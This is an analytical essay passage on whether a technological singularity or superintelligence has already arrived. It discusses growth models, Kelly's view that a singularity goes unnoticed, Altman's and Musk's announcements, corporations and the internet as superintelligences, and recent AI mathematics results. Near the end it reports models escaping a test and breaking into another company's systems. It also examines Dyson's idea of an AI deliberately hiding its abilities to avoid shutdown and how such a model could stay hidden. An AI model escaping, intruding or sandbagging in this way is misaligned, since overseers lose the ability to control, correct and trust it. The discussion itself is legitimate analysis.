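David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, tested this more directly in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, the growth rate can rise with the size of the economy, as in a hyperbola, but random shocks such as plagues and wars also push output up or down. He fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BC, and put output in that year at $1.6 billion (four million people producing $400 each).

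For each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, Roodman then fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated many possible paths forward. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included earlier fast growth. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past.

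This is the best quantitative support for Shalizi's view, and even the dates match. If the model were right, the chance of any particular three successive results all landing in the top tenth would be one in a thousand. The 14 dates contain twelve runs of three, so the chance of at least one doing so is closer to one in a hundred, which is still low. The data are the weak point, because economists have to guess most output figures from before 1800, and mistakes in those figures could make the later growth look more surprising than it was.

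The same test gave four low results in a row from 1990 onwards, so growth has recently been slower than the earlier pattern implied. Roodman explains why economists might have expected growth to keep accelerating. In his example, an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills over one generation, which doubles its output, and also doubles its technology, which doubles output again. With four times the output, it can invest four times as much. It then triples all four in the next generation, and output rises ninefold.

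In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson argues that the loop depends on population. New ideas become harder to find, so even steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing number of people looking for them. Growth could accelerate only while higher output led to more people. That link later weakened, so Davidson thinks nobody should be surprised that growth has not increased since 1880.

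If Davidson is right, growth jumped sharply in the nineteenth century and then stayed at the new rate for a long time. This is fairly close to what Shalizi described, but it differs from Bisson's flattened curve, because an economy that doubles every nineteen years has not levelled off.

Roodman's model, fitted to the whole series, still projects that output will reach infinity, with a median date of 2047. He thinks output could explode again if the long pattern continues, most plausibly through AI, though he does not believe it will become infinite. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, keeps the same median date and adds that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

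### Jacobs's and Vinge's replies

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs admired Shalizi's post but rejected its conclusion. He argued in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, that if people can debate whether a singularity has happened, it cannot be the one its "worshippers" are hoping for. "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all", he wrote, using the theological term for the end of the world.

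Jacobs is probably right about the hope, since someone waiting to escape death or meet a godlike mind will not be satisfied with the telegraph. But nearly everyone noticed the industrial revolution, and the debate is about whether to call it a singularity. Also, not everyone who predicted a singularity expected it to be unmistakable, as Vinge's soft takeoff shows.

A reader replied to Jacobs's post by quoting Vinge, who wrote in his 1993 essay that "superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" and that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Vinge was discussing von Neumann, who he thought had been talking about ordinary progress. Shalizi's case fails this standard by his own account, because he said that markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent in the way people are.

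Shalizi could reply that von Neumann's sense of the term is older, but this does not help him much. Ulam described the singularity as something that technology seemed to be approaching in the 1950s, decades after Shalizi's singularity had ended.

Shalizi and Vinge therefore disagree about the definition of the singularity. Vinge's definition requires a superhuman mind, so he would have no reason to change his view if historians found that British industry had grown twice as fast as they thought. Historical evidence matters more to the disagreement between Shalizi and someone who believes in a single smooth curve, because better estimates of output before 1800 could show whether Roodman's break was real or came from bad data.

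Shalizi ended by asking why science fiction keeps placing "a pale mirage" of the singularity in the future. He answered that people understand an age only as it ends, so writers are still dimly imagining the one that shaped them. That may explain some of the fiction, but it gives no reason to think superhuman intelligence is not coming. An earlier upheaval does not rule out a later one, and in Hanson's model the industrial revolution is part of the evidence that growth can jump again.

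## The view that people living through a singularity would not notice it

Most people who lived through the industrial revolution could see that their world was changing. Kevin Kelly, who regards the singularity as a mirage that moves with the observer, argues that a deeper change would be much harder to see, because people inside it would find life ordinary and only later generations would understand what had happened. If he is right, the singularity could already have come without anyone noticing.

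### Neurons and cavemen

In The Technium, Kelly lists four faults in the usual idea of a singularity and calls this one the most important. A mind consists of neurons, but no neuron can detect the mind. As a brain develops, a neuron could detect only that it had more and more neighbours. Kelly thinks people are in the same position when a society moves to a new level of organisation, because perceiving that level takes abilities that exist only there, and nobody has them until the change is over.

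Kelly's historical examples are language and writing. He retells a friend's joke about cavemen sitting round a fire 100,000 years ago. One suddenly announces that they are all talking, with words, and another accuses him of drinking. Kelly says the scene could never have happened, because singularities are visible "only in retrospect". The technology investor Esther Dyson suggested to him that waking up is similar, because a dreamer doesn't know that it is possible to be awake but understands the dream afterwards.

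Kelly also expected life to seem ordinary for the hundred years after 2006. Things would speed up, but this would only hide the real change, "a change in the rules of the game". People would slowly realise that they had tools for perceiving the new level, and had had them for a while.

When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added a preface calling a technological singularity "an ongoing illusion" that never comes. This is still compatible with the essay, which calls the coming shift real, if the illusion is the sudden break that people always see just ahead of them and the shift is a gradual change of level. He also allows in the preface that the shift may already have happened.

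### Benford's small group

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, wrote in a 1998 comment on Vinge that most people would miss a singularity because they would take no part in it. A small group might go "beyond view", and everyone else would "barely be aware". In Kelly's account, by contrast, everyone goes through the change without perceiving it.

He thought "a simple resistive term" could make any singularity non-singular. By this he meant that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt the runaway. In the equation for hyperbolic growth, it means subtracting something from the speed of growth. Suppose again that x starts at 1 and that k is 0.1 per year, so that x would reach infinity in ten years. If the resistance is proportional to x, as in

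dx/dt = 0.1x² − 0.05x

then x still reaches infinity, but after about fourteen years. If the resistance is proportional to the cube of x, as in

dx/dt = 0.1x² − 0.0001x³

then x levels off at 1,000. Benford's claim therefore holds only for resistance that eventually grows faster than whatever drives the growth. Breakdowns might do this if they multiply as a system becomes more complicated, but he gave no reason to think they always would. And a thousandfold increase would be hard to miss.

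Benford also expected the small group to depend on everyone else for physical power and to need protection from "outraged humanity", because "envy is eternal". But people would find it hard to be outraged by a group they were barely aware of. He may have imagined that they would resent a rich and secretive community without understanding what went on inside it. In that case, they would know the group existed and be ignorant only of its thoughts and plans. This is much less surprising, since most people already have little idea what particle physicists do.

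### Altman's gentle singularity

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman suggested that people do notice each advance but quickly get used to it. People who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel, and those who marvel at a medical diagnosis soon ask for the cure. He wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum people expect.

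Altman wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon, but that this was "much less weird" than it seemed it should be, since robots were not walking the streets and people still died of disease. He expected the 2030s to be wildly different from any earlier time in some ways, but thought people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He thought living through these changes would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

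Mathematics in 2026 is a good example of what Altman meant. His essay had said that the year would probably bring AI systems able to find new insights, and it did. In a podcast released that December, he said some people were already treating the models' mathematical results as unsurprising, although almost no expert in AI or mathematics had foreseen them in January. The remark appears in an edited Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026).

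Life may also feel normal because much of it has not changed yet. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) reports an August interview in which Altman said he had expected the language model GPT-4 to upend the software industry soon after its release in 2023, but had underestimated the inertia of companies and people, including himself. Even with Codex, OpenAI's software agent, he still opened his email, copied and pasted, and kept a to-do list much as he had for twenty years. This kind of calm should end when habits change, whereas people who have got used to a marvel may stay calm indefinitely.

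Neither explanation is as strong as Kelly's. Someone who has got used to an AI that writes novels has still perceived it, and could say how the present differs from 2020.

### The moving date

Altman and Elon Musk have both announced the singularity more than once.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Musk | "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" |
| June 2025 | Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" |
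| January 2026 | Musk | "Just the very early stages of the singularity" |
| July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
| July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" |
| December 2026 | Altman | "we are on the eve of the singularity" |

The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'* says Musk means the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, but this doesn't fit what he said later. At Davos in January 2026, he forecast AI smarter than any human by the end of that year or the next, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026). Later that month he wrote that the singularity was in its "very early stages", so he presumably thought it could begin before AI had overtaken people.

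That post was a reaction to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write to one another. Moltbook was weak evidence of a singularity because people may have written or prompted some of the most sensational messages, as Ma (2026) points out in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*. In late July Musk gave a more general reason, that "AI is already superhuman at many things" (quoted in The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 1, 2026*, 2026), but that has been true of computers for decades.

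Altman's dates are odder, since he put the event horizon in the past, then the singularity in the present, then the singularity in the future. His statements from June 2025 and December 2026 are compatible if we take the black hole metaphor literally, because a traveller crosses the horizon before reaching the singularity. The July statement, from an interview covered in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), doesn't fit. He said this was the moment that he and his colleagues used to discuss "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". He may have meant only that superintelligence had become a practical project.

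Even in December, Altman seems to have used the word "singularity" in two ways. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as agreeing with "the SF crowd", the people around San Francisco's AI companies, that this was the eve of the singularity. But in the same conversation he talked about what living through it had been like so far. The part he thought still lay ahead was perhaps full recursive self-improvement, which he described as a button that nobody had yet pushed. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he wanted limits on how fast and how far self-improvement could go.

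Journalists have had to supply their own definitions. ABC News took Altman to mean that AI could now improve itself, while Stanciuc describes the singularity as the point where change becomes too fast for people to follow. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of the speakers has defined the word, and that Musk was already using it in 2017. This complaint seems fair, because without a fixed meaning, a speaker can move the date without learning anything new about AI. Marcus prefers the wording of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in May 2026 that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity".

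Shortly before the July statements, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, denied that this proved anything about a singularity. He argued that the models were trying to complete a task people had set, that they had not chosen their own goals or become able to sustain themselves, and that OpenAI could still shut them down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

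These announcements are hard to reconcile with Kelly's argument. If nobody can perceive a singularity from inside, Altman and Musk cannot know that they are in one. Someone who believes the singularity has arrived can cite the announcements as testimony or use Kelly's argument to explain why most people notice nothing, but to do both they would have to explain why a few people can perceive it.

### Feeling it, dating it and detecting it

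The claim that people would not notice a singularity could mean that nobody would feel it, that nobody could say when it happened, or that nobody could detect it by any method. Kelly's examples support some of these claims better than others.

Language is a good example of a change that nobody felt. Suppose it took 50,000 years to develop. With 25 years to a generation, each generation saw one two-thousandth of the change, and children spoke almost exactly as their parents did. This explanation depends on the change being slow, while Kelly's depends on it being a change of level, so only Kelly's applies when a change of level is fast. If the shift he expected within a century took the whole hundred years, each generation would see about a quarter of it, which would be hard to overlook. Waking up takes moments, and people notice it at once, while some know that they are dreaming even before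 they wake.

The evidence from writing is more mixed. The first scribes in Mesopotamia, more than 5,000 years ago, kept accounts of goods such as grain and livestock, and several centuries passed before anyone wrote down literature. The scribes could not have known that their marks would lead to law codes, scriptures and science, so Kelly is right that they missed the importance of what they were doing. But people could see the change before it was over. Around 370 BC, when the Greeks had used their alphabet for about four centuries and most of them still could not read, Plato had Socrates warn that writing would weaken people's memories and make them seem wiser than they were.

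Altman's own account also counts a little against Kelly's claim that nobody feels anything. According to 凤凰网, he said in the December podcast that the strangest part of living through the singularity so far was how odd time had come to feel, and that he felt this more strongly than any other change in his life. His experience is hardly typical, since he runs one of the companies involved, but Kelly's claim was about everyone.

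The neuron is a poor guide to what people can perceive, because a neuron doesn't notice anything. People can study systems of which they are small parts. Economists, for example, measure inflation while living through it. Kelly could answer that people traded for thousands of years before anyone thought of "the economy" as a thing to study. That is a good reason to expect people to recognise a singularity late, but economists were still part of the economy when they recognised it.

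The claim that nobody could date a singularity is much more plausible. Language, for example, had no first speaker or first day. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about superintelligence, told a journalist that it was hard to know whether AI had already reached the boundary. The Star quotes him as worrying that this uncertainty leaves governments little time to agree on preventing a race.

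A change can be obvious even if no one can date it exactly. A five-year-old is easy to tell from a thirty-year-old, although no one can name the day a child became an adult. Some of the difficulty over AI also comes from the lack of a definition of the singularity. If Altman had said in 2025 that it would begin when an AI system designed its successor without human help, people could now argue about whether the evidence showed that this had happened, though they might still disagree by a year or two about the date.

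Language and writing do not support the claim that nobody could detect a singularity. A visitor from a society without writing could have watched a Mesopotamian scribe read out last year's accounts and seen that something remarkable was happening. People can also detect things they never feel. Nobody feels the Earth turning, but Léon Foucault demonstrated its rotation with a long pendulum in 1851.

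Bostrom recently compared the singularity to gliding over a black hole's horizon while "everything still seems the same as before", in an interview quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* He also judged AI by what it can and cannot do. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but said that current systems cannot keep learning, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

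In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) apply the same approach more strictly. They say a singularity needs machines that repeatedly improve themselves and machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence, and they find neither. A language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so it learns nothing lasting from the tasks it performs, and people have to start each new round of training. Marcus tries several other definitions, including loss of control, to which he answers that people can still switch the systems off.

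Some of these verdicts are open to challenge. Good's intelligence explosion runs through a series of machines, each designing the next, so a model does not have to alter itself while running. Riemer and Peter argue that human and machine intelligence do not lie on a single scale, and that asking which is greater makes no sense. If so, nobody could ever find that machines had surpassed people, whatever the machines did, and half of their test would be impossible to pass. But both sides are arguing about things people can examine, such as how training works and who starts it. Kelly's examples give no reason to think that all such evidence would be missing during a singularity.

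### What hindsight could settle

Kelly expects life to seem ordinary during a change of level, just as it would if no such change were under way. If he is right, the fact that life seems ordinary to someone in 2026 is not evidence for or against such a change.

Later generations could test Kelly's view more easily, since he concedes that the change is visible in retrospect. If historians in 2106, at the end of his hundred years, agreed that society had moved to a new level by the 2030s, they could read what people wrote at the time. Letters and surveys full of ordinary life would support him. Accurate descriptions of the new level by people living through the change would count against him, and Altman's and Musk's announcements might be among them.

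Historians can already test this view against earlier changes. Many people described the industrial revolution while it was happening, which is a problem for Kelly's view if it was a change of level. Kelly could reply that it wasn't, but he would then need a way to identify changes of level without first checking whether anyone noticed them, and his essay doesn't provide one.

Kelly's thesis is easier to confirm than to refute. If historians in 2106 find no new level, a follower of Kelly can say that they are still inside the change and need to wait longer. He gave a hundred years only as a rough expectation, and he wrote that charts drawn in 3006 would still show a singularity approaching.

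Altman's gradual version has a similar weakness. As Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, if the transformation begins while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, each new AI ability can count as another sign that the transformation has begun. Some of Altman's forecasts are easy to check, such as his suggestion that robots that can do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027. But he has not said what result, or how long a wait, would persuade him that he was wrong about the singularity.

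## The view that superintelligence is already here and goes unrecognised

People might also miss a superintelligence because they expect it to look like something else. Some writers count companies, states or the internet as a whole as superintelligences. Others think the AI systems people use every day already qualify. A machine could also be hiding its abilities, or a company could be hiding the machine. Companies, states, the internet and today's AI clearly exist, so the dispute is over whether they meet the definition of superintelligence. A hidden machine might easily meet it, but may not exist.

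### Companies and states

In *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), a talk to a hackers' congress, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called companies "very old, very slow AIs". He dated the arrival of AI to somewhere between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee.

Stross pointed out that a company is artificial, is treated as a person by the law, and pursues goals. It replaces its workers much as a body replaces its cells, and can dismiss even its chief executive. It has to bring in money or fail, whatever it sells. He compared this with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that would use up everything within reach to achieve its only goal, making paperclips. His real-world example was the car industry and the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it, which keep car sales going while road accidents kill about 1.25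 million people a year.

The political scientist David Runciman applies this view to states as well as companies. His literary agency, RCW, describes both on its page for his 2023 book *The Handover* as robots that people began building a few hundred years ago. On this view, the takeover by artificial agents that people fear from AI has already happened once. As Publishers Weekly summarises it, these "artificial persons" are superhuman in that they carry on projects that outlive everyone involved and handle more information than any individual could. Runciman is more careful than his agency, and Kirkus Reviews quotes him as calling companies and states "both like and unlike AIs".

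The agency adds that such bodies need never come to an end, but they often do. According to Stross, the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20.

Stross and Runciman make a good case that these bodies are powerful and hard to control. That does not make them intelligent, since an army can defeat any chess champion without being better at chess. Shalizi, who put markets and bureaucracies at the centre of his past singularity, denied that they were intelligent in the way people are. Stross's complaint that laws and governments increasingly serve companies instead of people could be true even if the companies were not intelligent.

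AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys experiments that give better evidence for group intelligence. In 1924 Gordon found that the average of a group's guesses at an object's weight was more accurate than individual guesses, and that larger groups did better still. In 1938 Thorndike found that groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In 1952 Taylor and Faust found that groups of four did no better than pairs at a game like twenty questions. Groups did better in most of the experiments, but these mainly compared small groups with ordinary individuals, while a superintelligence has to greatly exceed the best individual in nearly every field.

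Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence is even harder to meet. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he described it as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. "Current" meant the early twenty-first century, so no company or state of that time could qualify. Bostrom allowed that humanity today might seem close to superintelligent by the standards of the Ice Age. His definition is a reasonable way to mark out a future development, but it cannot show whether existing groups outthink people, which requires comparing them with individuals.

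### What groups can't do

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that a company is superhuman only at work it can divide among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because different teams can work on the wings, engines and electronics. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played Go in 2010, it could have done little better than its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion.

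Adding people to a group also does not speed up tasks whose steps must be done in order. *Are corporations superintelligent?* gives the example that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute.

A group can still outperform its average member on a task that can't be divided, by asking everyone for an idea and choosing the best. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* describes this method. A simple model for estimating how much it helps assumes that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, with quality measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread.

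| Number of ideas | Average quality of the best one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 above the mean |
| 10,000 | 3.9 above the mean |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 above the mean |

Making a group ten thousand times larger less than doubles the quality of its best idea. The group must also recognise that idea, which may take nearly as much skill as coming up with it.

Arbital's other example is a chess game from 1999, in which Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. The crowd had a day for each turn and could use computer analysis and advice from several young experts. One of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, kept an organised record of everyone's suggestions and their refutations. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never spent more time analysing a game.

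Kasparov's game against the crowd was closer than the result suggests. Later computer analysis showed that the crowd could have drawn until its mistake on move 54, and Kasparov admitted that he had been reading the voters' public discussion. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own, so the group was much stronger than its typical member.

The crowd did better in a more recent game. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* reports that the voters drew with Carlsen, the world number one, in 2025. They had five coaches, and the pieces on the back row started in random places. On the fifth move, 35% of the voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and it came only 700 votes behind the move they played. A year earlier, the former champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten about 70,000 voters, according to *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*.

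Arbital's example is a little out of date, but its argument still holds. An intellect that greatly exceeded the best human at chess would beat Carlsen easily. Falling short at chess alone would not matter much, since the definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, not every one. It matters if many other tasks are like chess, and Arbital includes business strategy among them, observing that people can often see a better plan than the one their company is following and that companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee.

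Markets are a harder case, because very few people can predict short-term share prices better than the market. But a commenter on AI Impacts' survey points out that nobody knows how to make a market design a nuclear reactor. A market is superhuman at one kind of problem, somewhat like a chess program.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* gives the best answer to Arbital, which is to count an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. On that basis, IBM beat Kasparov in 1997, two years before the crowd lost to him. This seems fair, since engineers, computers and money all contributed to the win. But the superhuman chess came from Deep Blue. The more an organisation's abilities come from its machines, the more the question becomes whether those machines are superintelligent.

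### The internet as one organism

Kevin Kelly argued that people cannot perceive a new level of organisation from inside it, but he still looked for one. His *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* (2008) proposes that all the world's connected computers form a single "One Machine" with behaviour of its own. Vinge's list of routes to superhuman intelligence had already included a network that wakes up together with its users. Kelly wanted a claim that evidence could refute, so he divided his proposal into four levels and made predictions for each.

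| Level | Kelly's evidence in 2008 | His prediction |
|---|---|---|
| I. A manufactured superorganism | The network grows by about 66% a year and uses 5% of the world's electricity. | It will keep growing, and its energy use per kilogram will approach that of a living thing. |
| II. An autonomous one | Data traffic shows feedback and similar patterns at every scale. | Within a decade, there will be more such patterns and traffic will manage itself more. |
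| III. An autonomous, smart one | Services such as Google's learn from their users and attract money, energy and talent. | It will learn more languages, answer more questions, handle more money and become harder to turn off. |
| IV. An autonomous, conscious one | Kelly offers only hints, such as faulty data packets of unknown origin. | It will develop a map of itself and a sense of what is not itself. |

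Kelly thought the machine had passed the first two levels and was entering the third. Almost nobody disputes that it has passed the first, which means only that people have built a very large network.

Kelly's evidence for autonomy is weaker. Internet traffic comes in bursts over seconds, minutes and hours alike, whereas telephone calls used to arrive more or less at random, so busy and quiet moments averaged out over longer periods. Kelly took the bursts as a possible sign of self-government, but network researchers had shown in the 1990s that a mixture of many small files and a few enormous ones is enough to produce this pattern.

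The predictions for level III have mostly come true. Cloud services handle more languages, questions and money than they did in 2008, and would be much harder to do without. But anyone who expected Google and Amazon to prosper would have predicted the same. Kelly wrote that the cloud seeks energy as an animal does, but managers at these companies decided to build the power plants and could explain why. His hypothesis would gain support if the network benefited itself in a way that none of its owners had wanted.

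For level IV, Kelly suggested disturbing the network's map of itself to see whether this disturbed the rest of the network. That test is too easy to pass, because routers already keep maps of where to send data, and errors in them cause serious trouble that nobody takes as a sign of consciousness. In February 2008, for example, a Pakistani telecoms company trying to block YouTube within the country sent out a false route by mistake and cut off much of the world from the site.

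The malformed packets are even weaker evidence. Researchers examined some 300 million packets in 2002 and found that a very small share were malformed. They could not explain about 5% of those, but unknown bugs are a more likely cause than a new mind.

A global organism might also be large without being clever. *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, a paper favourable to the idea of planetary intelligence, calls today's civilisation "largely incapable of exhibiting coherent intelligent behaviour" at a planetary scale. This looks right, because nearly everyone on Earth can now exchange messages, yet humanity still has great difficulty agreeing on a plan and carrying it out.

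### Human-level reasoning with a computer's memory

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that AI systems themselves are already superintelligent in his 2026 essay "Superintelligence is already here, today", which Asia Times republished. Computers have been superhuman at calculation and memory for decades, but people did not call this intelligence because computers could not converse, recognise complicated patterns or reason in words. Language models now do these things at roughly human level. In his view, adding these abilities to a computer's speed and memory was the "last mile", and the combination is already superhuman.

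For example, an AI can read most of a scientific literature in minutes, be expert in many fields at once and work without sleep. Smith also cites an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The system tried 6,000 combinations in each round, while a researcher might manage 20 or 30 in a good month. At that rate, one person would need about twenty years to complete a single round.

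Companies already do large amounts of work by hiring more people, but AI avoids some of the limits Arbital describes for companies. It can work through a series of steps faster than a person, and it doesn't have to explain everything to colleagues in meetings. Smith adds in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that anyone with the money can build more data centres, whereas the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate.

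Smith accepts that AI is "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others, but replies that human intelligence is jagged too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and his rabbit hears better than he does, but humans still took over the planet and nobody concludes that they are unintelligent.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection, but Smith's comparison with animals also weakens his case, because AI does not dominate people the way people dominate chimpanzees. He thinks it could take control of the Earth if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI. If taking over is the test of superintelligence, he agrees that AI still lacks these parts of it.

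In a later essay for Noahpinion, he wrote that superintelligence "is certainly here" but that most people still live much as they did before. He quotes Clifford Sosin, who thinks most people missed its arrival because it "turned out to be kind of incremental". Sosin invites doubters to talk to Anthropic's model Fable 5 for an hour, then to their ten smartest friends, and ask which was smarter.

Smith considers whether diminishing returns to intelligence could explain why so little has changed. The AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, which achieves less and less once the ball is nearly round. Two other critics of AI forecasts, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think people are already close to the limit in many fields. They predict that AI will never be much better than trained people at forecasting elections, because so much of the result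 depends on chance. Smith similarly suggests that AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing where to have lunch.

If this is true, it would explain how superhuman machines could arrive without attracting much attention. But it also makes Smith's conclusion harder to defend. Bostrom's definition covers general wisdom and social skills as well as science, and if nothing can greatly exceed the best people at judgement, AI has not done so. Smith would have to exclude fields with little room for improvement, which might be sensible but would change the definition.

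### The Riemann hypothesis and an easy exam

Smith's best evidence comes from mathematics, and most of it appeared after his first essay. In that essay, he reported that AI tools had helped settle about 100 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, mainly by finding answers already in the literature.

The results soon became much harder to dismiss. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in "The Exponential Time Refutation".

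On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, that he had worked on with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz).

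Generations of the best mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, so it is hard to describe the proof as merely human-level work done quickly, although a human expert did help. The other results were uneven. In October OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 problems, and Mowshowitz reported in "New Math from OpenAI" that the model had been given about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven. The failures are weak evidence about whether it is better than people, who may have failed on the same problems.

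Four days after the Riemann proof, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%. Mistakes in seeing what was in a picture accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

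The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so scores are presumably lower than they would be on a random selection of easy questions. But small failures add up in long tasks. If each step has an independent 97% chance of being right, a hundred steps will all be right only about one time in twenty. AI agents still often finish long jobs because they can check their work and try again, though this is not always possible outside a computer.

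The definition is also hard to apply to easy questions, because no intellect can greatly exceed people who already get nearly everything right. For these questions, it seems fairer to require only that a superintelligence be as reliable as a competent person. The best models come close to this standard in text but still fall short with pictures. In mathematics, they now appear to exceed the best people, at least at finding proofs.

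The claim that superintelligence has already arrived is therefore false by Bostrom's definition, though it comes much closer to being true than the same claim about companies or the internet. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses nearly the same definition and also treats superintelligence as still to come. Smith could adopt a looser definition that counts a system as superintelligent if it does enough important things that no person can. He would then need to say how many are enough, because a 1970s computer already did something no person could when it checked the cases in the four-colour theorem.

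### A machine that hides

George Dyson, a historian of technology, has suggested that a true AI might not reveal itself. A machine is less likely to achieve its goals, whatever they are, if frightened people switch it off. If it understands this and is not yet strong enough to resist, it has a reason to seem less capable than it is. Allen Tough, who studied the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, made a similar point to Kelly. He proposed inviting any intelligence on the internet to make contact, but warned that it might have "made a firm decision not to reveal itself".

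Kelly's essay makes the good objection that long before a machine could hide, it would be a "fragile baby" with only a glimmer of intelligence. Deceiving the people who build and test AI takes considerable skill, so earlier versions should try it and do it badly, which would give people some warning. This is less reassuring if ability rises in large jumps, or if developers mistake the clumsy attempts for ordinary faults. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the reasoning of leading models was becoming harder to monitor.

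A hidden superintelligence might be able to run on hijacked computers across the internet, but it would be very hard for one to develop there. Kelly mentioned networks of up to a million such computers. If each supplied a trillion calculations a second, together they would match about a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies train leading models on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, with far faster connections than home computers have.

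Electricity use would be easier to hide. An extra 100 watts for each of a million computers comes to 100 megawatts, but it adds only 72 kilowatt-hours a month to a household's bill, which many people would not notice. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses perhaps 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes. The power company would know about a customer that size, but not what its computers were working on.

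The view is most plausible if the superintelligence is a model that its developers trained and now run for ordinary customers. The company would already supply its chips and power, and the staff would have no secret to keep because they wouldn't know what it could do. To stay hidden, it would only have to perform below its real ability. Neither power meters nor whistleblowers could expose it, and its inactivity would look just like a lack of ability, which makes the idea hard to test. But as soon as it used its hidden abilities to get something done, it would have to use computing time, send messages or move money, which people could trace.

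### Models that companies keep back

AI companies have stronger models than the public can use. OpenAI's disproof in May came from an internal model, and its October results came from one it had not released. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI judged in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards.

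These cases are weak evidence for a secret superintelligence. The companies announced the results themselves, and they have good reason to do so because impressive models attract customers, investors and staff. The public knew about Mythos in April even though they could not use it.

To keep a much stronger model secret, a company would have to withhold it and also need its staff to keep quiet. It would not need to hide its buildings, because large data centres are normal and outsiders cannot see which model is running inside. If each person who knows has a one in a thousand chance of revealing the secret in any year, independently of the others, the chance that n people keep it for t years is 0.999^(nt).

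| People who know | Chance it survives one year | Chance it survives five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.7% |

The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and real leaks are not independent, but the number of people involved clearly matters a great deal. Small groups have kept important discoveries secret for a long time. Mathematicians at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but the agency did not reveal this until 1997, after outside researchers had discovered it for themselves.

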